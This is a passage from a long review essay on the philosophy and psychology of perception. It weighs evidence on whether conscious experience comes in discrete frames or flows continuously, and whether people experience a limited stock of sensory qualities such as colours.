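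The researchers fitted the model's other settings by hand to the first experiment, and the model then also reproduced the results of the later experiments. This shows that discrete windows can produce such results. It is weaker evidence that discrete windows are needed to produce them, because the researchers built the window into the model and did not fit an equally flexible continuous model.

### One window or many

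These boundaries apply to how the brain combines the features of one moving line, and may not apply to the whole of visual experience. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues note that offsets in one moving line do not affect the other line. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) showed people another object, such as a ring, while the lines were moving, and the offsets still combined. If every new object started a new frame for all of vision, the ring should have interrupted the process. Either a window stays open once it has begun, as Vogelsang and colleagues suggest, or each object has its own window.

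White objects that the brain combines information over different periods in different tasks. People can read a word whose letters appear at different times, as long as the whole series takes no more than 80 ms. They can combine three corners of a square over 240 ms, and they can sometimes recognise a letter when its two halves come 500 ms apart. He concludes in *Inference* that none of these periods can be the length of a general frame.

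This is a good objection to a frame of 400 ms for all perception, but Herzog and colleagues said in 2016 that percepts vary in length. Later work supports this. *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration* concludes that the length of integration depends on how much processing the brain has to do. In another two-stage model, from *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment*, a window can grow with the length of an unbroken series of salient stimuli.

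But variable windows make it harder to say that perception as a whole is discrete. Suppose a ball's colour takes 100 ms to process and a player's movement takes 400 ms. Proponents of the theory must specify whether we see the colour first or see both together. If we see the colour first, visual experience can change piece by piece, even if each piece appears all at once.

### The "too many percepts" argument

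Feature fusion also supports an argument that continuous theories predict too many percepts. People see one vernier that does not change. Herzog and colleagues argue that if conscious perception followed the processing continuously, people should instead see the offset of the first vernier, then a mixture of the two offsets, and then the offset of the second.

The argument works against a simple sliding window. Suppose a person sees, at each instant, the average offset over the last 100 ms, with right as +1 and left as −1. The first vernier is offset to the right and the second to the left. After 30 ms the average is +0.3. The second vernier brings it back to zero at 60 ms, where it stays until the first vernier starts to drop out of the window at 100 ms. The average then falls to −0.3 at 130 ms before returning to zero. The person should therefore see a small offset to the right, a straight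 vernier and a small offset to the left. Adding a delay of 300 ms would only make the same sequence start later.

These small offsets may be too weak or brief to notice, though that is less plausible for the moving lines. With a sliding window of 425 ms and opposite offsets 330 ms apart, the window would contain only the first offset for about a third of a second, yet observers cannot report it.

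Defenders of a continuous theory have a better reply if they allow that the brain can hold some information back. The brain could wait until it had settled the shape of the moving line, then add that shape to an experience that was otherwise changing continuously. There would then be only one percept of the line's shape, as Herzog and colleagues say, but experience as a whole would not update in steps.

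### Whether a late percept must be discrete

Much of the evidence for the two-stage theory shows that percepts appear late. As with masking, this does not show that they are discrete. Herzog and colleagues describe 400 ms as a lower bound on how long a percept lasts in the fusion experiment, but the experiment measures at most how long the percept takes to form. Once formed, the percept might last for a second or for a few milliseconds.

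For this reason, Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues think that colour phi is compatible with continuous perception (*In the interest of saving time*, 2018). Doerig and colleagues' reply addressed simple sliding windows, but the objection does not require the window to be simple.

Fekete and colleagues also argue that one static percept could not contain the whole movement in colour phi. If a single brain state produces the percept, they say, then either people do not really experience the disc in different places at different times, or their experience changes while their brain state stays the same. The second possibility would mean that the brain does not determine experience.

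Someone who believes in time labels can accept part of the first possibility. On this view, the percept represents the disc as in different places at different times, but the experience itself does not unfold. Fekete and colleagues agree that the brain need not use time to represent time, but they insist that some experiences come before others and that seeing motion involves a series of them. The two sides disagree about whether seeing a change requires an experience that changes, and timing postdiction more precisely would not resolve this.

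It also determines how much weight to give their evidence from the brain. They calculate that experiencing the disc in ten successive positions within 350 ms would require the brain to change state about 29 times a second. To see whether the visual cortex could switch that fast, they measured its response to brief stimuli in an awake monkey and used this to predict its activity at different switching rates. At two switches a second the predicted activity had clear steps, but at 20 a second it changed smoothly. They acknowledge that a highly nonlinear system might behave differently. More importantly, the two-stage theory needs only two or three percepts a second if each can represent motion with labels, so the result counts against the theory only if labels are not enough.

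Their objection to attractors does not depend on labels. A detailed visual percept involves many areas of the brain, and signals can take up to 20 ms to pass between areas with direct connections. It would be difficult for all these areas to settle together, especially while new input keeps arriving. Brain activity is also less synchronised when people are awake than under anaesthesia, whereas widespread attractors should make it more synchronised. If an attractor instead triggers a separate signal, contents might enter awareness suddenly and then change continuously.

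One could also resist the theory by denying that conscious perception is late. Michel and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming have argued from postdiction that people generally do not perceive a stimulus consciously until at least 350 ms after it appears. But people might become conscious of some things quickly and of others slowly. They could see that something was moving before they saw its exact shape, and later information could fill in or correct the first impression. In that case, postdiction would show how long a percept stays open to revision, but not when it begins.

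A baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 ms. If conscious perception takes 400 ms, the batter hits the ball before consciously seeing it leave the pitcher's hand. Michel accepts that unconscious vision could guide the swing, and suggests that prediction may help conscious perception catch up in ordinary life. If conscious perception instead starts early and then improves, the batter can consciously see the ball in time, though perhaps not in detail.

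The second view implies that people in the metacontrast experiments might briefly see the first offset and then lose it. Michel replies that observers cannot identify its direction even when they try, which is stronger evidence than their descriptions of how the lines looked. But observers would also fail if the later offset erased all memory of the earlier experience.

Researchers can test for lost experiences by making people answer quickly. In experiments by Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin, people judged whether a display contained a target that a later stimulus masked. They did much better when they answered fast than when they answered slowly, so information about the target seems to have been briefly available. Fleming and Michel could say that this information was unconscious.

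They also cite an experiment by Cowan and Greenspahn as evidence against an early impression that changes later. A target appeared on the left and then on the right, so that it seemed to move across. People had to respond either when it reached the end or when it seemed to pass the midpoint. If they had first seen the target at the end and filled in its path afterwards, they should have been slower to respond to the midpoint, but they were equally fast. However, they could have used an early impression of motion to respond to the midpoint, before they saw the path in full.

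Neither experiment shows which view is right. Either view is also compatible with discrete or continuous experience, since revisions might come in separate steps or merge smoothly.

### Whether awareness arrives abruptly or by degrees

Even if all the features of an object become conscious together, they might do so gradually, like a picture that fades in. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, looked for a brain signal that changes as sharply as people's reports do. They showed faces for 8 ms, each followed by a mask. The interval from the start of the face to the start of the mask varied in equal steps, but the rate at which people reported seeing a face did not:

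| Interval between face and mask | Faces reported as seen |
|---|---|
| 17 ms | 1% |
| 33 ms | 4% |
| 50 ms | 58% |
| 67 ms | 89% |
| 83 ms | 95% |

Reporting involves brain activity of its own, so in another part of the experiment the same people looked for occasional green rings and said nothing about the faces. Cohen and colleagues recorded EEG throughout and searched the recordings for a signal that barely changed between the two shortest intervals, rose sharply over the middle ones and then levelled off.

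When people were not reporting faces, a wave the researchers call the N2, between 250 and 290 ms after the face appeared, followed this pattern. An earlier wave, at 100 to 140 ms, was already larger at the 33 ms interval than at the 17 ms interval, although people reported almost no faces at either. A later wave called the P3b, which earlier studies had linked to consciousness, appeared only when people reported faces.

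The N2 is therefore a candidate sign of awareness, with two reservations. The researchers had to assume that people saw the faces equally often when they were looking for rings. The N2 also did not follow the same pattern when people reported faces. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the P3b may have overlapped with it and hidden it.

As with Kumar and Srinivasan's clarity ratings, averages alone cannot show whether awareness is all-or-none. If the N2 was either full-sized or absent on each trial, its size should have varied most from trial to trial at the 50 ms interval, where people saw about half of the faces. Cohen and colleagues tested this in 40 people. When participants did not report what they saw, the N2 varied more at 50 ms than at 33 ms, but not reliably more than at 67 ms, so the test did not settle the question.

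If the N2 accompanies awareness, people can become aware of a face before 300 ms. That would be evidence against a two-stage theory with a general delay of 350 to 400 ms, but not against one whose windows vary with the task.

### Continuous activity and discrete symbols

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, offers a hypothesis about what happens when information becomes available for report. Sensory areas of the brain represent the world in continuous patterns of activity, while reasoning and language use discrete symbols. Yang proposes that conscious access requires the brain to translate the first into the second. For example, the sight of different dogs from different angles produces many patterns of activity, and the brain translates them all into the symbol for a dog. In Yang's notation, the translation T is

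T: N(x) → s

where N(x) is a set of sensory states similar to x, and s is a single symbol. The symbol does not preserve the small differences between those states. This makes the format of the information discrete, but a translation could still take place at any instant. Yang makes five main predictions:

- Brain activity should have fewer independent dimensions after translation than before, and the reduction should be larger for stimuli that people consciously access.
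- Patterns for members of the same category should become more alike, while patterns for different categories should stay distinct.
- The strength of this change should predict, from trial to trial, whether a person reports an identical stimulus.
- The symbolic pattern should follow the sensory one after a delay that practice can shorten but not remove.
- Imagining something should partly recreate the sensory pattern, with less detail.

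Yang also expects symbols to produce sustained patterns, so a computer program trained to detect a face from brain activity at one moment should still succeed with activity from later moments. Cohen and colleagues found such a late, sustained pattern only when people reported the faces. If people also saw the faces when they were looking for rings, either access does not require a sustained pattern or people can see something without translating it into a symbol.

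Yang could accept the second possibility, because the hypothesis concerns access and does not address what experience is like. Under the hypothesis, the continuous activity also remains alongside the symbol. A person might therefore use one symbol for many shades of red and still experience the differences between them.

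## The view that experience is continuous and only its resolution is limited

Someone can reject frames and still think that there is a limit to how finely experience can be divided. White allows for a very fine grain set by neurons, which need about a millisecond to recover after firing, but he doubts that there are much longer units whose contents all change together. On the continuous view, experience changes piece by piece, whenever the brain finishes processing something. Limits such as the two-flash threshold are then limits of the processes that supply experience with its contents.

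### White's case against frames

If perception came in frames, different methods should give roughly the same frame length. The proposals White reviewed range from under 5 ms to 200 ms, and their supporters mostly ignored the evidence for other lengths. Ernst Pöppel, for example, argued for a unit of 30 ms, partly because people need similar gaps to judge the order of two sights, two sounds or two touches. In the study he cited, the gap was 20 ms when the criterion was 75 percent correct, and a stricter criterion would have made it longer.

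Pöppel also found peaks about 30 ms apart in people's reaction times, but such peaks can arise by chance. Vroon generated 1,200 random values, sorted them into 30 ms bins, and found strong peaks near 45 and 90 ms. Hans-Georg Geissler and colleagues proposed a unit of 4.57 ms, with longer periods as whole multiples of it. White compared this proposal with 81 published thresholds and found that 15 were within a tenth of a unit of a whole multiple, when about 16 would be expected by chance.

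This disagreement counts against theories that give frames a fixed length, but not against Herzog and colleagues' two-stage theory, in which percepts vary in length.

Long frames also seem too coarse for what people can detect. If frames lasted 140 ms and didn't preserve the order of events within them, an observer would correctly order two events 10 ms apart only about 54 percent of the time. Yet in several studies people noticed that two lights, sounds or touches less than 6 ms apart were not simultaneous. Many experiments have found that people can hear a silent gap of about 2 ms in a sound.

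White later became more cautious about the shortest figures. In one experiment listeners could apparently judge the order of sounds 0.2 ms apart, but they did so by noticing which speech sound each pair resembled. White (2020), in *The perceived present*, concludes that the evidence for perceived succession becomes convincing at about 20 ms. That still conflicts with a 140 ms frame, which would allow only 57 percent correct at a 20 ms gap. But it is compatible with frames of around 20 ms, which the earlier figures seemed to exclude.

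White himself suggested that even long frames could still be possible if we define a frame by when its contents are updated and do not require them all to seem simultaneous. A 100 ms frame could then contain a time label recording that event B came 5 ms after event A.

Timing also depends on the task. One group of researchers found that people needed a gap of 31 ms to tell the order of two tones of different pitch, 58 ms for clicks in opposite ears, 47 ms for identical lights in different places, and 107 ms for differently coloured lights in the same place. When people judge the brightness of a flash, the brain adds up light over about 150 ms for most flashes but about 300 ms for dim ones. White argues that this flexibility is useful because weak or noisy input takes longer to interpret, and that frames of fixed length would hinder it.

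An experiment by Di Lollo and Wilson in 1978 is harder to reconcile with regular frames. They showed people 24 dots in a five-by-five grid and asked which position was empty. The dots appeared in three flashes, so people had to combine all three. The last flash always began 10 ms after the first one ended, but the first varied in length. If frames run independently of the stimulus, only the gaps between flashes should matter, and these stayed the same. But the longer the first flash lasted, the more often people wrongly chose the position of one of its dots as the empty one. White's explanation is that the longer a flash lasts, the less of a visible trace it leaves, until at about 100 ms it leaves none.

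This is good evidence against frames that occur at regular intervals. But the result could fit a theory in which each percept ends when the brain has finished processing it, since the brain is more likely to have finished processing a long flash before the last flash arrives.

Many recent frame theories rely on brain rhythms, but White argues that periodic brain activity does not imply periodic experience. Suppose the brain checks for changes ten times a second and corrects a percept only when it finds one. The percept would be present throughout, and the brain might update its colour and position at different times. An ambiguous drawing can look the same for three seconds while a 10 Hz rhythm goes through 30 cycles. This objection applies to any inference from a rhythm to frames, whether or not the frames have a fixed length. It does not apply to the two-stage theory, which does not need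 a rhythm.

But White's question about storage does apply to the two-stage theory. If the contents of experience change together, the brain has to hold anything it finishes processing early until the next update. White asks why the same information should be unconscious while the brain holds it and conscious once it enters a frame. Herzog and colleagues can answer that brain activity has not yet settled into a stable state, but they would still have to explain why settling makes a content conscious.

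Discrete frames would also delay experience. With 100 ms frames, something ready 1 ms after an update would reach experience 99 ms late. Frames would make the senses harder to combine, too. If vision had 100 ms frames and hearing had 70 ms frames, their boundaries would coincide only every 700 ms, and the brain would need some rule for matching sounds to sights in between.

White thought it very unlikely that frames cover all of perception, or even one whole sense. He did not claim to have refuted them, and he acknowledged that frames within particular processes would be harder to rule out.

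### The perceived present and the timeline

White instead proposes a "perceived present", a store that holds a large amount of information very briefly. Each piece of information enters when the brain has finished processing it and stays for at most about 100 ms after the stimulus changes or ends. If a face appears on a screen for 500 ms, information about it can remain in the store for about 600 ms. Pieces of information enter and leave at different times, so the store's contents never all change at once.

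Everything in the store carries a "present" marker and may also carry markers for order and duration. If event B follows event A by 30 ms, both can be marked as present for up to 70 ms once B has entered the store, while another marker records that A came first. Two events could therefore both seem to be happening now and also seem to happen one after the other.

The "present" marker is never quite accurate. People cannot report seeing anything until at least 130 ms after it appears, and the brain may need more than 400 ms to register whether a face is looking straight at them. The brain marks each result as present when it is ready, which hides these different delays.

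White's figure of 100 ms comes mainly from one study, in which people saw a shape for 13 ms and then another shape up to two seconds later. In a priming task, the first shape had its largest effect when the second came 133 ms later. A task that required people to compare the shapes produced a peak at 240 ms. White thinks the brain had finished processing the first shape by 133 ms and passed it to a longer-lasting memory at 240 ms, so something must have held the information in between. But the two peaks come from different tasks, so the interval between them may not measure how long any one store lasts. White presents the figure as a hypothesis to be tested.

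*The perceptual timescape* (White, 2024) describes the longer-lasting store as holding information for up to about a second and marking how long ago each event happened. Information can enter it without passing through the perceived present, which could help explain postdiction. In colour phi, for example, the brain might record the disc's movement as having just happened without ever having marked it as happening now.

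Hogendoorn's proposal in *Perception in real-time* (2022) is similar but gives more weight to prediction. A ball travelling at 90 miles an hour covers about 13 feet in 100 ms, so we would see it well behind its true position if the brain relied only on signals that had already arrived. Hogendoorn suggests that the brain represents a whole timeline at any moment, predicting ahead to make up for delays and revising the earlier part when new information arrives.

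The timeline fits the idea that people have an early experience which the brain later corrects. This weakens the argument from postdiction to discrete perception, but it does not show that experience is continuous. The same is true of White's theory, which is about how the brain stores information. In his 2024 paper, White deliberately takes no position on whether that information is conscious.

### One timescale or several

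Singhal and Srinivasan (2025), in *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness*, looked for direct evidence that visual awareness involves more than one timescale. They used a method called continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a series of bright patterns and the other sees a fainter image. At first people see only the flashing patterns, and the image becomes visible later. The patterns changed 1, 4, 10 or 25 times a second. Forty-eight people took part, 12 in each of four experiments:

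| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Press a key when a hidden face becomes visible | Slowest at 4 Hz |
| Find a hidden oval and say which edge of a box it is nearest | Slowest at 10 Hz |
| Press a key when four notched discs become visible | Discs that formed an illusory square appeared sooner at 1 and 4 Hz, but not reliably at 10 or 25 Hz |
| Press a key when a visible face fades from view | Slowest at 1 Hz |

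Singhal and Srinivasan conclude that entering awareness, searching with attention, grouping shapes and leaving awareness have different timescales. If a single frame rate governed all four, and flicker near that rate disrupted them most, the same flicker rate should have been the most disruptive in every task.

The evidence for four separate timescales is weak, however. The difference between 4 and 10 Hz in the first experiment and the difference between 1 and 25 Hz in the last both fell just short of statistical significance. The third experiment was meant to show a special effect of 25 Hz, but the advantage of the illusory square was also unreliable at 10 Hz.

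The two experiments with faces might also have a single explanation. Judging by the size of the differences, hidden faces appeared soonest and visible faces lasted longest at 1 Hz, with 25 Hz second in both cases. Both results would follow if patterns that flash once a second are bad at hiding faces. Singhal and Srinivasan reject this explanation because an earlier study found strong suppression near 1 Hz, but the patterns in that study changed smoothly rather than flashing.

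Comparing the first two tasks gives the best evidence for different timescales. A 10 Hz flicker slowed the search for the oval much more than a 4 Hz flicker did, whereas the 4 Hz flicker, if anything, impaired face detection more. The tasks used different images, though, which may have contributed to this difference.

Someone who believes in a single frame rate could still say that the flicker affected processes that finish before a frame is formed. They would then need evidence for the frame itself, because the rate of any one visual process would not reveal it. Singhal and Srinivasan prefer to think of experience as extended in time, but they acknowledge that their results also fit a period of unconscious processing followed by a percept.

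### A succession of feelings

The most familiar argument for continuity is that experience seems continuous. But William James pointed out that having feelings one after another is not the same as feeling that they follow one another. To hear a melody, a person must be aware of several notes together, in order.

This is a problem for a series of isolated frames. White argues that each frame would have to contain information about the one before, and questions how discrete the frames would then be. But a frame can carry information about its predecessor and still begin and end abruptly, just as a diary page can refer to the previous page and still be a separate page.

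Philosophers disagree about how people can be aware of successive notes together. On the retentional view, which goes back to Edmund Husserl, a momentary experience represents an interval of time. When you hear the second note of a melody, your experience also presents the first as just past. Supporters need to explain how hearing a note as just past differs from hearing it as present, since hearing both notes as present would be hearing a chord. They also need to explain how it differs from ordinary memory, because people seem to perceive movement and melody directly.

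On the extensional view, the experience lasts as long as the short stretch of melody it presents. These stretches overlap, so if you hear do and re together, and then re and mi together, it might seem that you should hear re twice. The philosopher Barry Dainton answers that the two experiences share a part, so you hear re only once.

The disagreement affects what we can infer from the apparent smoothness of experience. On the extensional view, the experience of a moving ball unfolds along with the movement it presents. If the movement seems to have no breaks, that is at least some evidence that the experience has none. On the retentional view, a momentary experience can represent smooth movement, so the movement could seem smooth whether such experiences follow one another continuously or in jumps.

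### How integrated information theory explains felt flow

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives an unusually detailed account of how a momentary state could contain a feeling of flow. According to the theory, an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a physical system in its current state. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) use "an experience" to mean the shortest moment of experience. Adopting James's distinction, they hold that such a moment can contain a feeling of succession without being a succession of feelings.

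They analyse the felt present into parts called moments. Suppose the present contains the notes do, re and mi. One moment covers do and re, and another covers re and mi. These two moments *connect* because they overlap on re, which is also a moment. They *fuse* because together they make up a longer moment, do-re-mi, which *includes* them both. Each moment is also *directed*, meaning it seems to point away from now, towards what has just passed. Grasso and colleagues think the experience of space involves similar relations without this direction, and that this is why space feels extended but does not seem to flow.

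They then look for a physical system with the same structure. Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, modelled a row of seven units, each connected more strongly to its neighbour on one side than on the other. Sensory input passes along a separate delay line, so the row always contains a trace of recent sounds, with the newest at one end and the oldest at the other. If each unit's state covers about 30 ms, the row as a whole covers:

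7 × 30 ms = 210 ms

Seven units can form 127 groups, counting single units. Comolatti and colleagues calculated that 79 of these have causes and effects that cannot be reduced to those of their parts. The causes lie nearer the "now" end of the row and the effects nearer the "then" end. This is meant to account for the direction of felt time. The groups of neighbouring units also overlap, combine and include one another, as the theory requires of moments.

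The theory predicts that the felt present should be longer if the row has more units, and that the shortest moment should be longer if the units update more slowly. Stimulating one end of the row should affect whether a sound seems to be happening now or to have just happened. Changes in the connections should alter how fast time seems to pass, even if brain activity stays the same.

These predictions are hard to test because nobody knows yet which parts of the brain, if any, contain such rows. Comolatti and colleagues suggest the auditory cortex as one possibility. The explanation also depends on IIT's claim that experience is identical to a causal structure. A critic could accept that the model has the same structure as felt time and still deny that the model would feel like anything.

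Even so, the model shows that felt flow does not require infinitely many parts. It has only seven units, which change state in steps of about 30 ms. In the theory, time feels unbroken because neighbouring moments fuse, which a finite number of moments can do. Wiese looks for the source of felt continuity in a hierarchy of representations that cover different lengths of time. A person's representation of a whole melody, for example, might persist while those of single notes come and go.

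### What smoothness can prove

The smoothness of experience rules out some kinds of frames. Suppose a ball crosses your view at 20 degrees a second. If you saw it in static frames of 100 ms, it would jump two degrees between frames, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, and you would probably notice. With frames of 5 ms, each jump would be a tenth of a degree and much harder to see. Longer frames could also go unnoticed if each one represented the ball as moving.

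Introspection is also a poor guide to short periods of time. Comolatti and colleagues note that estimates of the felt present range from James's 12 seconds down to 300 ms, depending partly on the criterion used. They think time is harder to examine than space because attention shifts at a limited speed. So someone looking for 10 ms gaps in their own experience may be unable to find them even if they exist.

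People experience movement as continuous, which is more than failing to notice gaps. This continuity belongs to the content of experience, and it counts against steps in the experience itself only if an experience must share the temporal structure of what it presents. The extensional and retentional views disagree about whether it must.

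## The view that we have a limited stock of sensory qualities

Even if experience is continuous in time, its qualities might change in steps, because people may be able to experience only a limited number of pitches or colours.

The idea of counting sensation in steps goes back to Gustav Fechner, the German physicist whose *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) founded the measurement of sensation. Fechner used the JND as a unit. He assumed that every JND adds the same amount to a sensation, so that going from 100 grams to 102 feels like the same increase as going from 1,000 to 1,020. By Weber's law, each JND multiplies the stimulus by 1 + k, so the number n of JNDs between a weak stimulus I₀ and a stronger one I is:

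n = ln(I / I₀) / ln(1 + k)

If k is 0.02, there are 35 JNDs between 100 and 200 grams and another 35 between 200 and 400. Each doubling of the weight therefore adds the same amount to how heavy it feels. This relationship, in which sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, is Fechner's law.

Measuring something in a unit doesn't imply that it changes in steps of that unit. Someone can measure a child's height in centimetres without thinking that children grow a centimetre at a time. Since the 1870s, critics have accused Fechner of bad mathematics and of confusion about how just noticeable differences (JNDs) relate to his law. Dzhafarov and Colonius think these critics misread him, though they put much of the blame on his terminology. The American psychologist S. S. Stevens, who disparaged Fechner's theory in the 1960s, had earlier defended a theory on which sensation does change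 in steps.

### Neural quanta

Georg von Békésy, who found the steps in the hearing threshold that Stroud took as evidence for perceptual moments, devised the first version of this theory. Stevens, Clifford Morgan and John Volkmann developed it in *Theory of the Neural Quantum in the Discrimination of Loudness and Pitch* (1941). They proposed that the auditory system responds to changes in loudness and pitch in fixed units, or quanta, and that anything short of a whole quantum has no effect.

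In experiments, people notice a growing share of changes in a sound as the changes get larger. This seems to conflict with the theory, because if hearing worked in fixed steps, a listener should miss every change below a certain size and notice every change above it. The theory explains the gradual increase by the amount of stimulation left over between steps.

Suppose one quantum corresponds to 2 Hz of pitch. A steady tone excites a whole number of quanta and leaves a remainder of less than 2 Hz, too little to excite another. The listener's sensitivity drifts, so the remainder varies, and every value is equally likely. Drift can also add or remove one quantum when the tone has not changed, so listeners ignore changes of one quantum and report a change only if the tone adds two at once. A rise of 2 Hz never adds two quanta, and a rise of 4 Hz always does. A rise of 3 Hz adds two if the remainder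 is at least 1 Hz, which happens half the time.

In general, for a quantum of size Q and an increment ΔI between Q and 2Q, the chance that the listener notices is:

P = (ΔI − Q) / Q

The predicted graph is a straight line that rises from zero at one quantum to 100 percent at two. To test this, Stevens and his colleagues played a steady tone and briefly raised its loudness or pitch every few seconds, by the same amount many times in a row. Individual listeners' results often fell close to a straight line, and the smallest change they always noticed was roughly twice the largest they never noticed.

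Signal detection theory, which attributes missed changes to noise rather than steps, predicts an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. The two are hard to tell apart because an S-shaped curve with the same average and spread differs from the straight line by at most about six percentage points. With 100 trials at each size of change, chance alone typically shifts the observed rate by four or five points.

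The method may also have favoured a straight line. In a long run of identical increments, a listener who hears most of them can guess when the rest will come. In 1944, George Miller and Wendell Garner mixed increments of different sizes in random order and got S-shaped curves. Defenders of the theory could answer that random order makes listeners change how many quanta they require. If a listener required one quantum on a quarter of trials, two on half and three on the rest, the graph would have three straight sections, steepest in the middle, much like an S. But if the required number can vary in this way, the theory no longer makes the distinctive prediction that first supported it. John Corso reviewed the experiments in 1956 and did not think they had established the theory.

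The psychologist Stephen Link agrees that the data, especially those from Stevens, fit the straight line well, but argues that Stevens and his colleagues derived the line incorrectly from the theory of quanta. If he is right, the theory does not predict the result that seemed to confirm it.

Even if the quanta are real, they might not be steps in experience. As Link describes the theory, one stage of the auditory system preserves the exact size of the response, while another retains only which criteria the response exceeds. If what a person hears depends on the first stage, loudness could vary continuously even though decisions about it rely on steps.

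### Papineau's hundred colours

A more recent argument for a small stock of qualities, in Papineau's *Can We Really See a Million Colours?* (2015), starts from how well people can compare colours. People can tell apart well over a million surface colours when they see them side by side. But when they see two surfaces at different times, Papineau reports, most can reliably judge sameness and difference for only a few dozen colours, a figure he takes from a 1955 experiment by Hamwi and Landis.

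Most philosophers infer from the first ability that people can have more than a million different experiences of colour. They assume that a person must have one response to the left patch and another to the right before noticing that the two differ. Papineau thinks instead that the visual system can register a difference between neighbouring patches directly, just as someone can see that two people differ in height without knowing how tall either is.

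Papineau therefore proposes two mechanisms. A "surface classifier" assigns each surface to one of a limited number of colours. He uses about a hundred as an illustration, but the real number depends on how the brain works and may be a few dozen for some people and several hundred for a painter. A "difference detector" compares the light from neighbouring regions. It might register which is redder, yellower, more saturated or brighter, but it discards the absolute amounts.

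Suppose that orange 23, orange 24 and so on are surfaces that each differ from the next by one JND. The two mechanisms would respond to two pairs of them as follows:

| Pair | Surface classifier | Difference detector |
|---|---|---|
| Orange 23 beside orange 24 | Both orange | The left one is redder |
| Orange 27 beside orange 28 | Both orange | The left one is redder |

Each mechanism gives the same output for both pairs, so looking at the first pair can be exactly like looking at the second. On the usual view this is impossible, because all four surfaces look different when seen alone. Papineau compares his view to hearing about two samples from a friend who can see them. He thinks that if the friend told you that both are orange and that the left one is redder, less yellow, less saturated and brighter, you would learn nothing more about their colours by looking for yourself.

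If Papineau is right, neither a person nor an artificial subject would need a million colour qualities to see a million colour differences. Someone looking at a smooth gradient within orange would see change all along it without having a separate response to each shade. He also thinks his view explains how each pair of neighbouring colours in a long series can look alike while the two ends look different.

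His first argument is about what colour vision is for. One use is recognising things, such as a robin or a ripe cherry. Robins differ slightly in colour, and a single scarf changes colour over time, so very fine categories would make recognition harder. Another use is finding the edges of objects. A shadow changes the brightness of a surface but usually not the mixture of wavelengths it reflects, so a small difference in wavelength is often a better sign of a real edge than a difference in brightness. Edge detection therefore benefits from as much sensitivity as possible. The argument explains why coarse categories are useful, but the brain could form them from a finer response that also contributes to experience.

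The physiology better supports two mechanisms. Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, fire when neighbouring regions send contrasting colour signals. These "double-opponent" cells can help find an edge, but they cannot determine which colours lie on either side of it.

Brain damage can also separate the two abilities. People with cerebral achromatopsia say that everything looks black, white and grey, yet some can easily find a boundary between surfaces that differ only in wavelength. Papineau thinks they have lost the classifier and kept the detector. Other patients can no longer see shapes but still experience hues, and they mistake changes in lighting for changes in the colour of objects. These cases are good evidence that the brain classifies colours and detects differences between them in separate ways. They do not show that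 the number of classifications is small, because brain damage could destroy or spare a classifier with a million outputs as well as one with a hundred.

Papineau also appeals to introspection. He says a picture of the spectrum seems to fall into bands of orange, yellow and green with fairly definite boundaries. But he thinks people experience loudness and pitch as varying continuously, so he and Stevens disagree about which qualities come in steps. The bands show that categories affect how colours look, but a person could still experience many different yellows within the yellow band.

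### Whether memory loses the shades

People might match colours poorly after a delay because they forget what they saw. Papineau acknowledges this possibility, and his view does not require the stock of colours to be as small as a few dozen. According to Hedrich, in *Human colour perception*, the 12 observers in Hamwi and Landis's experiment looked at ten colour chips for 105 seconds, then tried to find them among 672 or 168 chips after delays of 15 minutes, 24 hours and 65 hours. Those delays leave plenty of time to forget a shade, so poor matching is weak evidence that the observers never experienced it.

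People also remember colours better when they have names for them. This suggests that memory is the problem, but Papineau points out that learning names might instead increase the number of responses a person can have.

The philosopher Diana Raffman had used the gap between seeing and remembering to argue for the opposite conclusion, that experience is finer than thought. Her target was conceptualism, the view that people experience only what they have concepts for. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, reconstructs her argument with two blues that a person can tell apart side by side but not one after the other:

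1. The two blues produce different experiences even when the person sees them at different times.
2. To have a concept of the first blue, the person must be able to remember it when the second appears.
3. If conceptualism is true, the person must have a concept of the first blue in order to experience it as that shade.
4. The person could not tell the blues apart, so they did not remember the first one.

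It follows that people can experience a shade without having a concept of it. The second premise is Raffman's memory constraint. Philippe Chuard objects to this kind of requirement with the example of someone who loses all memory of their own past but can still identify a triangle. Mandik replies that the argument needs only a weaker generalisation, which is that over a few seconds people tend to remember what they have conceptualised. For example, readers do not confuse red with blue in the time it takes to turn a page.

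The memory constraint alone is not an objection to Papineau's view, because he agrees that people have few colour concepts. He disputes the first premise. If both blues produce the same response when seen alone, the person has no difference to forget. Mandik also rejects this premise, and suggests that each blue, seen alone, might look simply light blue. Kelly (2001), by contrast, argues in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* that people can have different experiences of colours they could not recognise again. But using this kind of argument against Papineau requires evidence of different experiences that does not come from comparing the colours side by side.

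Testing people after shorter delays could help. If they forget fine shades, they should be nearly as precise after a fraction of a second as with no delay and get worse as the delay grows, whereas if they have only about a hundred responses, they should be imprecise from the start. Hedrich lists experiments by Nilsson and Nelson with delays from 0.1 to 24.3 seconds, and by Francis and Irwin with delays of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds. But good performance at the shortest delays would not refute Papineau, who suggests that cells involved in motion vision might detect small changes in colour from one moment to the next. An experimenter could try to prevent this by showing a different colour between the two being compared.

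Another experiment Hedrich lists used a one-second delay and 55 samples that she describes as orange. Its two observers found colours within one category harder to judge. Both sides can explain this, since people might remember the category better than the shade, or they might experience little more than the category.

### Colours that are far apart

A better test is to show two colours at the same time but not next to each other. This requires little memory, and a detector that compares adjacent surfaces should not help much. Papineau mentions in a note that people become much worse at seeing colour differences as the distance between surfaces grows. But *The comparison of spatially separated colours* (Danilova and Mollon, 2006) reports only a modest decline.

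Their observers looked at a fixed point while two coloured patches appeared for 100 ms, too briefly for the eyes to move from one to the other. The centres of the patches were 2 to 10 degrees apart, and at 2 degrees the edges touched. Observers judged which patch was redder or, in separate sessions, which was bluer. Both colours varied from trial to trial, so observers could not do well by judging only one. A control experiment confirmed this, as observers needed a much larger difference when the researchers removed one patch.

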